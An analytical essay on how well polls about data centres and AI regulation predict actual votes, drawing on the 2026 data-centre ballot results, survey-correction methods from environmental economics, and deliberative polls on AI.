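Voters in dozens of American communities decided measures about data centres in 2026, so we can compare some AI-related polls with real votes. A vote is a fairer test of a survey about public policy than a purchase is, because the vote and the survey both concern a rule for everyone. Anyone judging by California's egg sales would have wrongly predicted that voters would reject the ban on small cages.

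### Why people have reason to vote honestly

Suppose a town will build a park and charge every resident $20 if a majority votes yes. A resident who values the park at $30 gains $10 if the measure passes, and one who values it at $10 loses $10. Neither can gain by voting against her own interest, however the others vote. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) gives two conditions for this result, drawn from work by Richard Carson and colleagues. Payment must be compulsory if the measure passes, and the vote must not affect what other offers people get. If residents expect the council to propose a $10 park after a defeat, some who are willing to pay $20 may vote no.

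A fundraising appeal fails the first condition. Free riding makes donations too low, as with the rainforest. Survey answers about donations may be too high, because someone who wants the park can make a campaign more likely by saying she would give.

Economists have tested the theory in laboratories by promising each participant a known sum of money if a measure passes and charging everyone a fee. Across four such studies, 556 of 603 votes (92%) matched the voter's financial interest, and most of the mistakes involved small sums. Voters in a real election may not study a measure closely, but they have no reason to vote against their own view.

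Votes are much less reliable when people know they are hypothetical. At a sports-card show in Arizona, Craig Landry and John List asked groups whether everyone in the room should pay for a ticket stub from a famous American football game. At $5, 33% voted yes when the vote was real and 84% when it was hypothetical. At $10, the figures were 19% and 75%. Carson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with baseball tickets and found a smaller gap, with 46% voting yes in the real vote and 60% in the hypothetical one.

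### Surveys set beside real referendums

Before paying for a referendum, a committee in the village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, wanted to know whether residents would support a public water supply. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, compared the resulting survey with the vote that followed. The survey described the same project and asked households to vote for or against it at one of several costs. At $250 a quarter, the cost in the real referendum, 48.4% of survey respondents voted yes, compared with 45.7% of voters in the referendum.

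Johnston did not recode any answers or warn respondents about exaggeration, so the match is impressive. Respondents also had reason to think the committee would use their answers, unlike the card collectors in the hypothetical vote. But the village was small, and the difference of 2.7 points had a p-value of 0.69, which implies a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The survey could have overstated support by as much as 16 points without the test detecting it.

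Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, studied a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They asked residents how they would vote, kept only the answers of verified voters, and compared these with the results from each precinct. The survey matched the outcome, and estimates of willingness to pay from the survey and the vote did not differ significantly.

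This design removes a pollster's usual uncertainty about who will turn out. It also makes the test easier than the one most AI polls would face, because respondents knew a vote was coming and could follow the local debate. Johnston's respondents answered before anyone had scheduled a referendum, so their position was closer to that of someone answering a poll about a possible AI law.

How undecided respondents are counted can change a survey's result. In a separate study of a Corvallis vote on buying open space, Vossler, Kerkvliet and two colleagues found that the survey agreed with the vote if they counted most undecided people as "no". If 50% of a sample says yes, 30% says no and 20% is undecided, leaving out the undecided people gives 62.5% support, while counting them all as "no" gives 50%. A campaigner can therefore make an even split look like a large majority by reporting only people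 with an opinion.

These studies are good evidence for surveys that describe one local project and state what each household would pay. Few AI polls do either.

### How support shrinks during a campaign

Even an accurate survey can go out of date once a campaign begins. In his 1984 book on American ballot measures, David Magleby found that opinions on many measures were unstable and that early support often eroded. In 1998 Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argued that voters who are unsure, or who hear conflicting claims, tend to vote no because they know what the status quo is like. Campaign consultants often advise against starting a campaign with much less than 60% support. The loss of support varies too much between measures for anyone to correct a poll by subtracting a standard number of points.

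Support for a policy can fall sharply between polls and a binding vote, as it did with compulsory labels for GM food, which more than 90% of Americans had favoured in polls. In September 2012, a poll for the *Los Angeles Times* and the University of Southern California found 61% in favour of Proposition 37, a California labelling measure, and 25% opposed. The "no" campaign, funded mostly by food and biotechnology companies, then warned that labels would raise grocery bills. It spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the other side. Support was down to 44% in late October, and the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

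Some people who had supported the measure in September must have changed their minds or stayed at home, because 61% would still have voted yes even if every undecided voter had voted no. Voters in Washington, Oregon and Colorado also rejected labelling over the next two years.

California's Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires, is a newer but weaker example. Voters rejected it in November 2026 after the "no" side had raised about ten times as much as the "yes" side, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). ABC News gives no earlier polls, however, so we can't tell whether the measure lost an early lead. The result is more useful as a warning that a state measure that threatened AI companies could face well-financed opposition, since Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to a committee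 opposing the tax.

### The 2026 votes on data centres

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. The rest included zoning rules and requirements that voters approve large projects. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, such as proposals to rezone land for them.

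Voters approved 27 of 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 favourable measures. The result is more convincing because it covers both kinds of measure. If people had voted no whenever they were unsure, most of the restrictions would have failed, and if they had tended to say yes, the rezonings would have passed.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across these contests rejected data-centre development. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) uses a consultancy's slightly different count of 45 measures. In both counts, only one contest did not go against data centres.

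All six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66% to 34%) to require voter approval for large tax-financing districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, although at least one was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

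Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception in November. Residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an additional independent technical review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The measure would not have banned such projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the vote was simply about data centres. Supporters blame the campaign, in which the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers urging a "no" vote. One organiser complains in Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome.

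On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, became the second town to break the pattern of voting for limits. Its voters approved two measures, for $50 billion and $5 billion, that allow the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). With these added to the 47 measures counted in McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, voters had chosen limits in 46 of the year's 49 measures as of 5 December. Two more votes are due this month. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on banning data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

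Harwood and Clarksville each had a data centre under construction, and neither vote directly decided whether it would be built. McCauley makes this point about Clarksville's bonds, and Harwood's measure would have applied only to later projects. Some residents who disliked the buildings may have seen little to gain from voting "yes" in Harwood or "no" in Clarksville. KUAR (2026), a public radio station in Arkansas, reported in July that some Clarksville residents hoped the data centre would bring good jobs and more money for schools and roads, while others worried about utility bills and whether the city was giving away too much.

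### What the polls had shown

National polls had shown similar attitudes for more than a year. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. In an October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans by USC researchers, 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 76% said the same about AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

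| Date | Poll or vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | National poll cited by Fortune | 44% would welcome a data centre nearby |
| Spring 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% opposed local data centres |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 57% chose no local data centres, 21% chose data centres with no AI-specific rules |
| Summer 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 61% opposed local data centres |
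| October 2026 | USC, reported by Millman | 78% said government regulated data centres too little |
| 3 November 2026 | Local votes, reported by Mahoney | 77% voted against data-centre development |

The USC figure almost equals the share of votes, but this is mostly coincidence. A person who wants more regulation of data centres may be happy to have a well-regulated one nearby. The USC sample also covered the whole country, while the votes came from a few dozen communities.

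The AI Policy Institute's June question was closer to the choice on most ballots, because rejecting a restriction usually left a town with its existing rules, which rarely mention AI. Among respondents who chose a side, 57 out of 78, or 73%, preferred no data centre. In the same survey, more respondents preferred data centres with AI guardrails to a local ban. No town offered voters that alternative in November, so the second question would have predicted the results poorly even if it measured opinion correctly. To forecast a vote, a pollster has to ask about what will happen if the measure fails.

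The polls also correctly showed that the opposition crossed party lines. In the USC poll, 69% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted more regulation of data centres, and voters approved restrictions in Ohio, Kansas and Florida as well as in California.

### Why 40 of 41 overstates the opposition

Communities rarely vote on data centres unless somebody has organised against one. Mahoney notes that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a rezoning needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the people who had voted in the last election for governor. Any town where opponents gather that large a share is likely to vote for limits. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 signatures of the roughly 5,000 they needed, so Joplin never voted and does not appear in the count. In Clarksville, petitions with 425 signatures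 were enough to force the votes, and the opponents lost.

Suppose opposition averaged only 45% across the country but varied widely, and only towns where it exceeded 60% held votes. Nearly every vote would then go against data centres, even though most Americans did not oppose them. The actual results therefore can't confirm the national percentages, but they do show that opponents in the places that voted were numerous enough to win a secret ballot, often by a wide margin.

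The 41 contests were not independent tests either. Bonatesta's breakdown shows that 21 took place in Ohio, including four rezoning questions in Wilmington. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, mostly in Illinois. With those excluded and Wilmington counted once, voters still chose limits in 28 of 29 contests.

There is some reason to keep advisory votes in the comparison. Carson and colleagues argue that people have the same incentive to answer honestly as in a binding vote if the result makes officials more likely to do what the majority wants. Poe and Vossler describe an experiment in which students voted on whether everyone should pay for a campus recycling bin. The students' willingness to pay was about the same in binding and advisory votes, and about twice as high in a hypothetical one. However, an Illinois voter who expected the council to ignore the result was in a situation closer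 to the hypothetical vote.

Some residents may also have voted "no" to get a better offer. The theory requires that a vote not affect later offers, but a developer who loses a rezoning vote can return with more money for schools or a promise to protect residents from higher power bills. Rogelberg reports that companies such as OpenAI are already promoting data centres with promises of community benefits. A "no" vote is therefore weak evidence that residents would refuse a data centre on any terms.

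People could also vote for limits on data centres without being worried about AI itself. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. Mahoney emphasises utility costs and pollution. Someone who used ChatGPT every day and did not fear advanced AI could still object to noise or strain on the local water supply.

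### What the votes imply for AI safety laws

The 49 measures dealt with where developers could build data centres, who had to approve them and how cities would pay for them. None concerned whether companies should test AI models before release, report accidents or stop building more powerful systems. No American electorate appears to have held a comparable vote on an AI safety law.

The data-centre results still weaken the argument that people express hostility to the AI industry only to pollsters, because majorities acted on it when they had the chance to vote, including in Republican states. The results are much weaker evidence that a safety law would pass. Residents can see a data centre and may expect it to raise their own bills, and most would notice little loss from a ban. The benefits of a safety test are harder to see, and opponents could argue that it would make AI products more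 expensive or let China catch up.

GM labelling is probably the better comparison for a statewide vote on AI safety, since it also pitted a popular but rather abstract rule against companies with large campaign budgets. Support for Proposition 37 fell by about 12 points between the September poll and the vote. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions. The same fall would lower that range to between 47% and 66%, so most versions would still win, but the least popular would lose. This calculation shows only how much of a lead a campaign could remove. A safety measure might lose less support if a serious AI accident occurred during the campaign, or more if opponents found a flaw in its text.

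To find out whether a particular AI law could pass a referendum, a pollster should show respondents the proposed ballot wording, the law's likely cost and the strongest argument from each side, and count undecided people as "no". The institute's question about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act met part of this standard, and the act's 69% support would still be a majority if it fell as much as support for Proposition 37 did.

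## Correcting a survey before and after it is run

A poll that shows people the ballot wording and the cost is still hypothetical, because nobody who answers it has to pay. Economists have developed several methods to bring such answers closer to what people would really do, some by changing the questionnaire and others by adjusting the answers afterwards. They seem to help, since people typically overstated much less in the corrected surveys that Atozou and colleagues collected. But most of these methods correct only for exaggeration, and an honest answer from someone who has never thought about AI safety can still mean very little.

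### Cheap talk

In 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor tested a script to be read to participants before a hypothetical question. They called it "cheap talk", a game theory term for statements that have no direct consequences and bind nobody. Participants heard that people in earlier surveys had said they would pay more than they really would, and were asked to answer as if the money were real. In the laboratory, their hypothetical answers then matched those given when the money was real.

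Later results were less consistent. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) tallied eight estimates of the cheap talk script's effect, including the original one. The script eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and pushed answers below real payments in one. Some studies found that it worked mainly on people who did not know the product well. In John List's auctions of sports cards, for example, it lowered the bids of ordinary collectors but not those of experienced dealers.

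Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk cut stated values by about 20% on average. It worked better for public goods, and when researchers also reminded people of their budgets or used another correction. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, gives a figure of 41% from Penn and Hu's 2018 review. That figure is a share of the gap between stated and real values, whereas the 20% is a share of the stated value.

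Suppose people say they would pay $100 but would really pay $50. A 20% cut brings the answer down to $80, which closes $20 of the $50 gap, or 40%. In general, if *c* is the cut and *R* is the ratio of stated to real payments,

share of the gap closed = *c* / (1 − 1/*R*).

| Ratio before correction | Stated | Real | After a 20% cut | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $100 | $80 | $80 | 100% |
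| 1.58 | $100 | $63 | $80 | 54% |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $80 | 40% |
| 4 | $100 | $25 | $80 | 27% |

If the ratio is below 1.25, a 20% cut overcorrects. This risk is smaller than it looks from the table, because Penn and Hu found that cheap talk had a larger effect where the bias was larger. They suggest that some studies found no effect because there was little bias to remove.

People who hear a cheap talk script also learn which way to move their answers. A respondent who was not exaggerating may lower her figure anyway, to be cooperative. A sponsor who wants a low value for AI safety could therefore use a long, stern script and describe it as good practice. Readers should ask to see the script, and preferably the results from a random group that did not get it.

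### Certainty follow-ups

Patricia Champ and colleagues suggested in 1997 that people overstate what they would pay because they are unsure, and an unsure person says yes more easily when no money is involved. They asked people whether they would donate towards removing roads on the north rim of the Grand Canyon, and then how sure they were of their answer on a scale from 1 to 10. They counted a "yes" only if the person chose 10. The recoded answers came close to what a separate group actually gave.

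In Loomis's tally, recoding did better than cheap talk. It eliminated the bias in six of ten estimates, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) also found recoding more effective than cheap talk. It worked about equally well with a numerical scale and with labels such as "probably sure" and "definitely sure".

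Crane reports that certainty follow-ups reduced the gap by 99% on average. An overcorrection in one survey can cancel an undercorrection in another, so this average doesn't show that the follow-ups get nearly every survey right. The adjustment can also be very large. Penn and Hu set aside eight outliers before their main analysis, and in six of them recoding had changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

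The analyst has to choose the cutoff, and there is little evidence for any particular one. Loomis reports that counting only answers of 7 or above matched cash donations reasonably well in several studies. But people can free ride by donating less than the cause is worth to them, so a cutoff that matches donations may be too strict for a tax that everyone has to pay. The North Scituate survey came within three points of the real referendum result without any recoding, so any cutoff that removed many "yes" answers would have made it less accurate.

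### An example of recoding

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers ask 1,000 people to vote on an AI safety levy of $50 a year per household. Six hundred vote yes, 300 vote no and 100 say they don't know. The researchers then ask the 600 yes voters how sure they are.

| Lowest certainty that counts as "yes" | "Yes" votes | Minimum average value per household |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 600 (60%) | $30.00 |
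| 6 | 520 (52%) | $26.00 |
| 7 | 460 (46%) | $23.00 |
| 8 | 370 (37%) | $18.50 |
| 9 | 240 (24%) | $12.00 |
| 10 | 150 (15%) | $7.50 |

The last column gives a cautious figure because it counts the programme as worth exactly $50 to every remaining "yes" voter and nothing to everyone else.

A campaigner could report 60% support and an opponent 15% from the same answers. The claim that most people would vote for the levy holds at a cutoff of 6 but not at 7, and no experiment on AI has settled which cutoff to use. The money value depends less on the cutoff. If the programme cost $11 per household, it would be worth its cost at every cutoff except 10.

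Recoding also treats the two sides differently, because it changes an unsure "yes" to a "no" but leaves an unsure "no" as it is. Suppose 60 of the 300 "no" voters also rated their certainty below 7. Leaving out unsure people on both sides gives 460 votes to 240, or 66% in favour, compared with 46% under the standard recoding. The standard version makes sense for questions about payments, where experiments have shown that people err towards yes. It makes less sense for an ordinary opinion poll, which asks nobody to pay, so researchers have no real payments to check a cutoff against.

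Champ and two colleagues later advised researchers who are unsure which cutoff is right to report results for several. Anyone given survey results for only one cutoff should ask for results at others.

### Consequentiality

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in a 2007 paper that people who think a survey might affect policy will give whichever answer is most likely to get them the result they want. If they think it can't affect anything, no answer serves them better than another, and economic theory gives no basis for interpreting their answers. Researchers should therefore convince people that the survey could affect policy, and word the question so that the truthful answer is also the one most likely to get them the result they want.

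According to Loomis's summary, this requires that payment be compulsory, as in a real referendum, that respondents believe the result could affect them, and that they choose between only two options. The last condition rules out many choice experiments. Given three AI laws to choose from, someone who thinks her favourite has no chance may pick her second choice to keep out the third, as voters often do in elections with several candidates.

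Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau extended the theory to surveys that ask a series of two-way choices, and tested it in Quebec with tree-planting projects. Some participants made choices that could cost them real money, while others knew only that policymakers would see the results. Participants in the second group made much the same choices as those in the first if they thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy, but not if they thought their answers would have no influence.

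Other tests had similar results. At the sports-card show, far more people voted yes in a hypothetical vote than in a real one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when voters were told that the result might count. Crane reports an average reduction of 95% in the gap.

Researchers can't randomly assign the belief that officials will listen to a survey. People who want a policy may be more likely to hold that belief, so counting only those who do can bias the sample towards "yes". Loomis describes a survey by Vossler and Watson before a Massachusetts town voted on a property tax for open space and historic buildings. In the vote, 53.5% said yes, compared with 50.7% of all survey respondents and 57.4% of those who thought the survey consequential. Leaving out the sceptics therefore made the forecast slightly worse.

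Researchers also can't honestly tell people that a survey will influence Congress if it won't. A government department drafting an AI rule can truthfully say that its survey will influence the rule, unlike a company that only wants a figure for a press release. This is a reason to trust surveys that decision-makers commission, although decision-makers may also want a particular answer.

### Oaths, enforced choices and the Bayesian truth serum

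Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues asked laboratory participants to sign an oath to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". Loomis calls the results promising, and a later experiment with students also found that an oath removed hypothetical bias. The oath seems to work better when combined with cheap talk. Nobody knows whether ticking a box in an online panel has the same effect as signing a paper in front of a researcher.

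Researchers can also make some of the choices real. If they tell participants that they will carry out the choices of one in 200, picked at random, everyone has a reason to answer truthfully, and the survey costs a small fraction of what it would cost to pay everyone. An AI company could use this method in a survey about subscriptions, but it wouldn't work for a safety law, because researchers can't impose a law on only one household in 200.

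Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood asked people what they thought others would pay. People may exaggerate their own generosity to look good, but they have no such reason to exaggerate a stranger's. In two laboratory experiments, the answers matched what people actually paid. The method is riskier for surveys about AI, because people can misjudge each other on that subject. The students who guessed how many of their peers used AI may have made this mistake.

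Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, combines both kinds of question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share).

Suppose 40% of people say they would pay for a safer chatbot, but the group predicted 25%. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone else scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People who hold a view usually think it is more common than other people do, so they should expect their true answer to be more common than the group predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

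Few respondents could follow this reasoning, so researchers mostly just tell them that truthful answers earn more. In Lee's Facebook experiment, the truth serum and a cheap talk script together closed about 60% of the gap between the hypothetical and real medians. They raised the amount people would accept, so they did more than make people cautious with money. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from the serum.

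Loomis warns that too many corrections can push a survey's estimate below what people would really pay. For example, an analyst who recodes unsure answers and then halves the result has probably corrected for the same exaggeration twice.

### What these corrections leave untouched

None of these techniques changes who answered. If a panel has too many heavy users of AI, a certainty question will record how sure the heavy users are. The techniques also don't remove a loaded description of the policy, or make people willing to pay more for a programme that does more.

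The main weakness of these corrections is that they don't tell people anything about the subject. Cheap talk and oaths are meant to get an honest report of what someone thinks, which is little help if the person has not thought about it. A certainty question identifies some of these people, but others are sure of things that are false. A good description of the policy helps, and some researchers go further by teaching respondents about the subject before asking for their opinion.

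### Informed polls on AI

An informed poll gives people a briefing and arguments from both sides within the questionnaire. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels that took about 20 minutes. One proposal in the survey would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover.

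Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, and rated each one. Each argument in favour was convincing to 77% to 84% of respondents, and each argument against to 59% to 69%. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests. In the end 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 20% opposed it.

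This is better evidence of support than answers to a question that mentions only benefits, because people backed the tests after reading serious objections. It has weaknesses, though. In the first pair of arguments, 83% found the case for testing convincing and 60% found the case against it convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. Some of them may have been weighing the arguments, but others may agree with almost any well-written paragraph. The description of the proposal also compared the tests with those for new drugs, which most people approve of, and the survey didn't tell people what the tests would cost a household.

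Some of the 79% support was also mild. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", only 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% of the sample therefore favoured a proposal they found no better than tolerable.

The poll can't show whether the briefing changed any minds, because nobody answered the question before reading it. Withholding the briefing from a random group of respondents would have shown this at little extra cost.

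The choice of policies also affects what a survey can show. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that most policies it tested on AI and 13 other topics had bipartisan support in every battleground surveyed. But the pollsters had picked nearly all of the questions because the policies had won bipartisan support in earlier surveys that briefed respondents. The result confirms that those policies are popular, but it can't show how often the parties' voters agree. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) avoids some of this problem by testing 79 economic policies, with arguments for and against. A list that long lets readers see whether support for one policy is unusual.

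### Deliberative polls on AI

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if people had time to study an issue. Researchers survey a sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a day or a weekend. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without attending. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University has run most of the deliberative polls on AI, several of them with Meta.

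The forum with the most detailed results took place in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met over a weekend to discuss how chatbots should behave. Afterwards, the share who thought AI had a positive impact had risen in all four countries, including from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States.

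Chang and colleagues compared participants in the deliberation with a control group on 36 questions about how chatbots should behave. In the United States, the two groups' opinions changed by significantly different amounts on only four questions, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest American difference concerned whether a chatbot should use people's past conversations without telling them. Average support fell by about 0.96 points on a ten-point scale among participants, but it also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so more than a third of the weekend's apparent effect also occurred among people who never attended. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, where chance would produce about seven, so deliberation did change some opinions, though usually not by much.

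Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports larger changes from a November 2025 forum, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has positive effects on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| I should control when AI glasses process and record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
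| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Knew what it means for an AI model to "hallucinate" | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants became more positive about AI and more supportive of rules for it, so a company that cites the first row should also cite the third. They learned some vocabulary but little about how the technology works. That may not matter for a question about glasses in classrooms, but it matters more for a question about whether companies can control advanced AI, because the answer depends partly on how such systems work.

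Some of the changes came from people who stopped saying "don't know". Support for glasses that decide what to record but ask permission first rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, while the share without an opinion fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. Among people with an opinion, support barely changed, from 48.5% to 48.1%. The lab gives before-and-after results only for participants, not for the control group, so we can't tell how much of any change came from the forum.

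Other deliberations have dealt with government use of AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian study with a control group, in which people became more supportive after learning about specific uses, including parole decisions and the placement of refugees. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. An assembly like this can produce workable rules, but 40 people are too few to estimate what percentage of the county would support them.

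Small samples also limit deliberative polls. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Even a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Attendance is a bigger worry than sample size. For the American part of the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of its opt-in panel. A third were interested in taking part, and 393 of the 968 people invited did. Weighting can correct for their age and education, but not for their willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Turnout was also lower among invited participants (41%) than in the control group (61%), so the two groups may have differed by the end even if they were alike at the start.

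Sponsors can shape the agenda even when outside experts check the briefing for balance. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as having to approve each action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them. Answers to those questions can't show whether people want companies to build agents at all.

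The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explicitly removed that option. In this earlier exercise, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to respond to the results. Participants could add their own statements, and wrote all of the five most popular ones. But the organisers deleted any submissions they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This was reasonable for a project meant to advise a company that builds AI, but it means the results are not evidence that the public accepts AI development.

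Even a perfect deliberative poll measures only what people would think after a weekend of study, which most voters will never do. It therefore gives a minister good evidence of which rules people would accept once they understood them, but it is a poor forecast of a referendum, in which most people learn about the question from advertisements.

### A model question

Researchers can build several of these corrections into one short survey. All the figures in this draft are invented, and a real survey would need evidence for each.

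> Congress may vote on a law about the most powerful AI systems. Independent experts would test each new system before its release. A government agency could block any system that made serious fraud much easier to commit. Experts disagree about how well this would work. They estimate that it would prevent between 10% and 30% of serious fraud committed with AI. New AI products would also reach the public about three months later than without the law. If the law passed, every household would pay $50 a year in extra tax. Your household would have $50 a year less to spend on other things. Supporters say it is better to find dangerous flaws before criminals do. Opponents say the tests would delay useful products and help foreign competitors. If there were a vote on this law today, how would you vote? (For / Against / Don't know) How sure are you of your answer, from 1 (not at all sure) to 10 (completely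 sure)? How likely do you think it is that this survey will affect what Congress does, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (very likely)?

Researchers should vary the tax at random, perhaps between $10 and $400. To check for insensitivity to scope, they should tell a random half of the sample that the tests would prevent between 40% and 60% of such fraud. They should also randomize the order of the two arguments.

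Researchers could then ask people who vote against the law whether they would support it if it cost them nothing. This separates those who dislike the policy from those who dislike the price. The question has to come after the vote so that it can't affect how people vote.

Another random group should see only a one-sentence description of the law, with the same tax and the same answer options. Their votes would show roughly what people think now, and comparing the two groups would show how much the extra information affects votes. The published results should give the shares for, against and unsure before any recoding, followed by the "yes" share at several cutoffs.

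The draft is about fraud rather than an AI catastrophe because experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ too much to state as a range like "between 10% and 30%".

### Which correction addresses which fault

The evidence ratings in this table are judgements based on the studies above. Almost none of those studies tested a correction on a question about AI policy.

| Correction | Fault it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
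|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Exaggerated payments | Good that it lowers answers, mixed that it makes them accurate | Can push honest answers down |
| Certainty follow-up | Unsure people who say yes | Good for donations and purchases, weak for votes | The analyst chooses the cutoff |
| Consequential yes-or-no vote with a compulsory payment | Careless or strategic answers | Good | Needs a real link to a decision |
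| Honesty oath | Exaggerated payments | Promising, mostly from laboratories | Little known about online use |
| Enforcing a random share of choices | Exaggerated payments | Good for products | Impossible for laws |
| Asking what others would pay | Wish to look generous | Limited, two laboratory experiments | People misjudge others |
| Bayesian truth serum | Careless or untruthful answers | Limited | Hard to explain to respondents |
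| Briefing with arguments on both sides | Ignorance and one-sided wording | Moderate | The sponsor writes the briefing |
| Deliberative poll | Ignorance and lack of reflection | Moderate that opinions change, weak that the changes last | Few people attend, and voters do not deliberate |
| Varying the size of the benefit | Answers that ignore how much a policy does | Good for detecting the fault | Does not repair it |
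| Probability sample | Unrepresentative respondents | Strong | Expensive, and many people still refuse |

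## Deciding how much weight a survey should carry in AI policy

Even when a survey accurately shows that most people want an AI rule, the government's technical advisers may think the rule is useless, and the minister has to choose between them. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who does what constituents want, and a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, saying he owed them his judgement as well as his effort. He then supported freer trade with Ireland, which Bristol's merchants opposed, and gave up the seat in 1780 when it was clear he would lose. Voters can still hold a trustee to account at the next election.

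### Whether the public should decide technical questions

The democratic case for following public opinion begins with consent, because the public will live with the risks of AI and elects the people who regulate it. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that rules that ignore public opinion may lose legitimacy and work less well. Many policy questions are also about values. An engineer can estimate how long a safety test would delay a useful product and how many accidents it would prevent, but has no special authority on how much delay is acceptable to prevent an accident.

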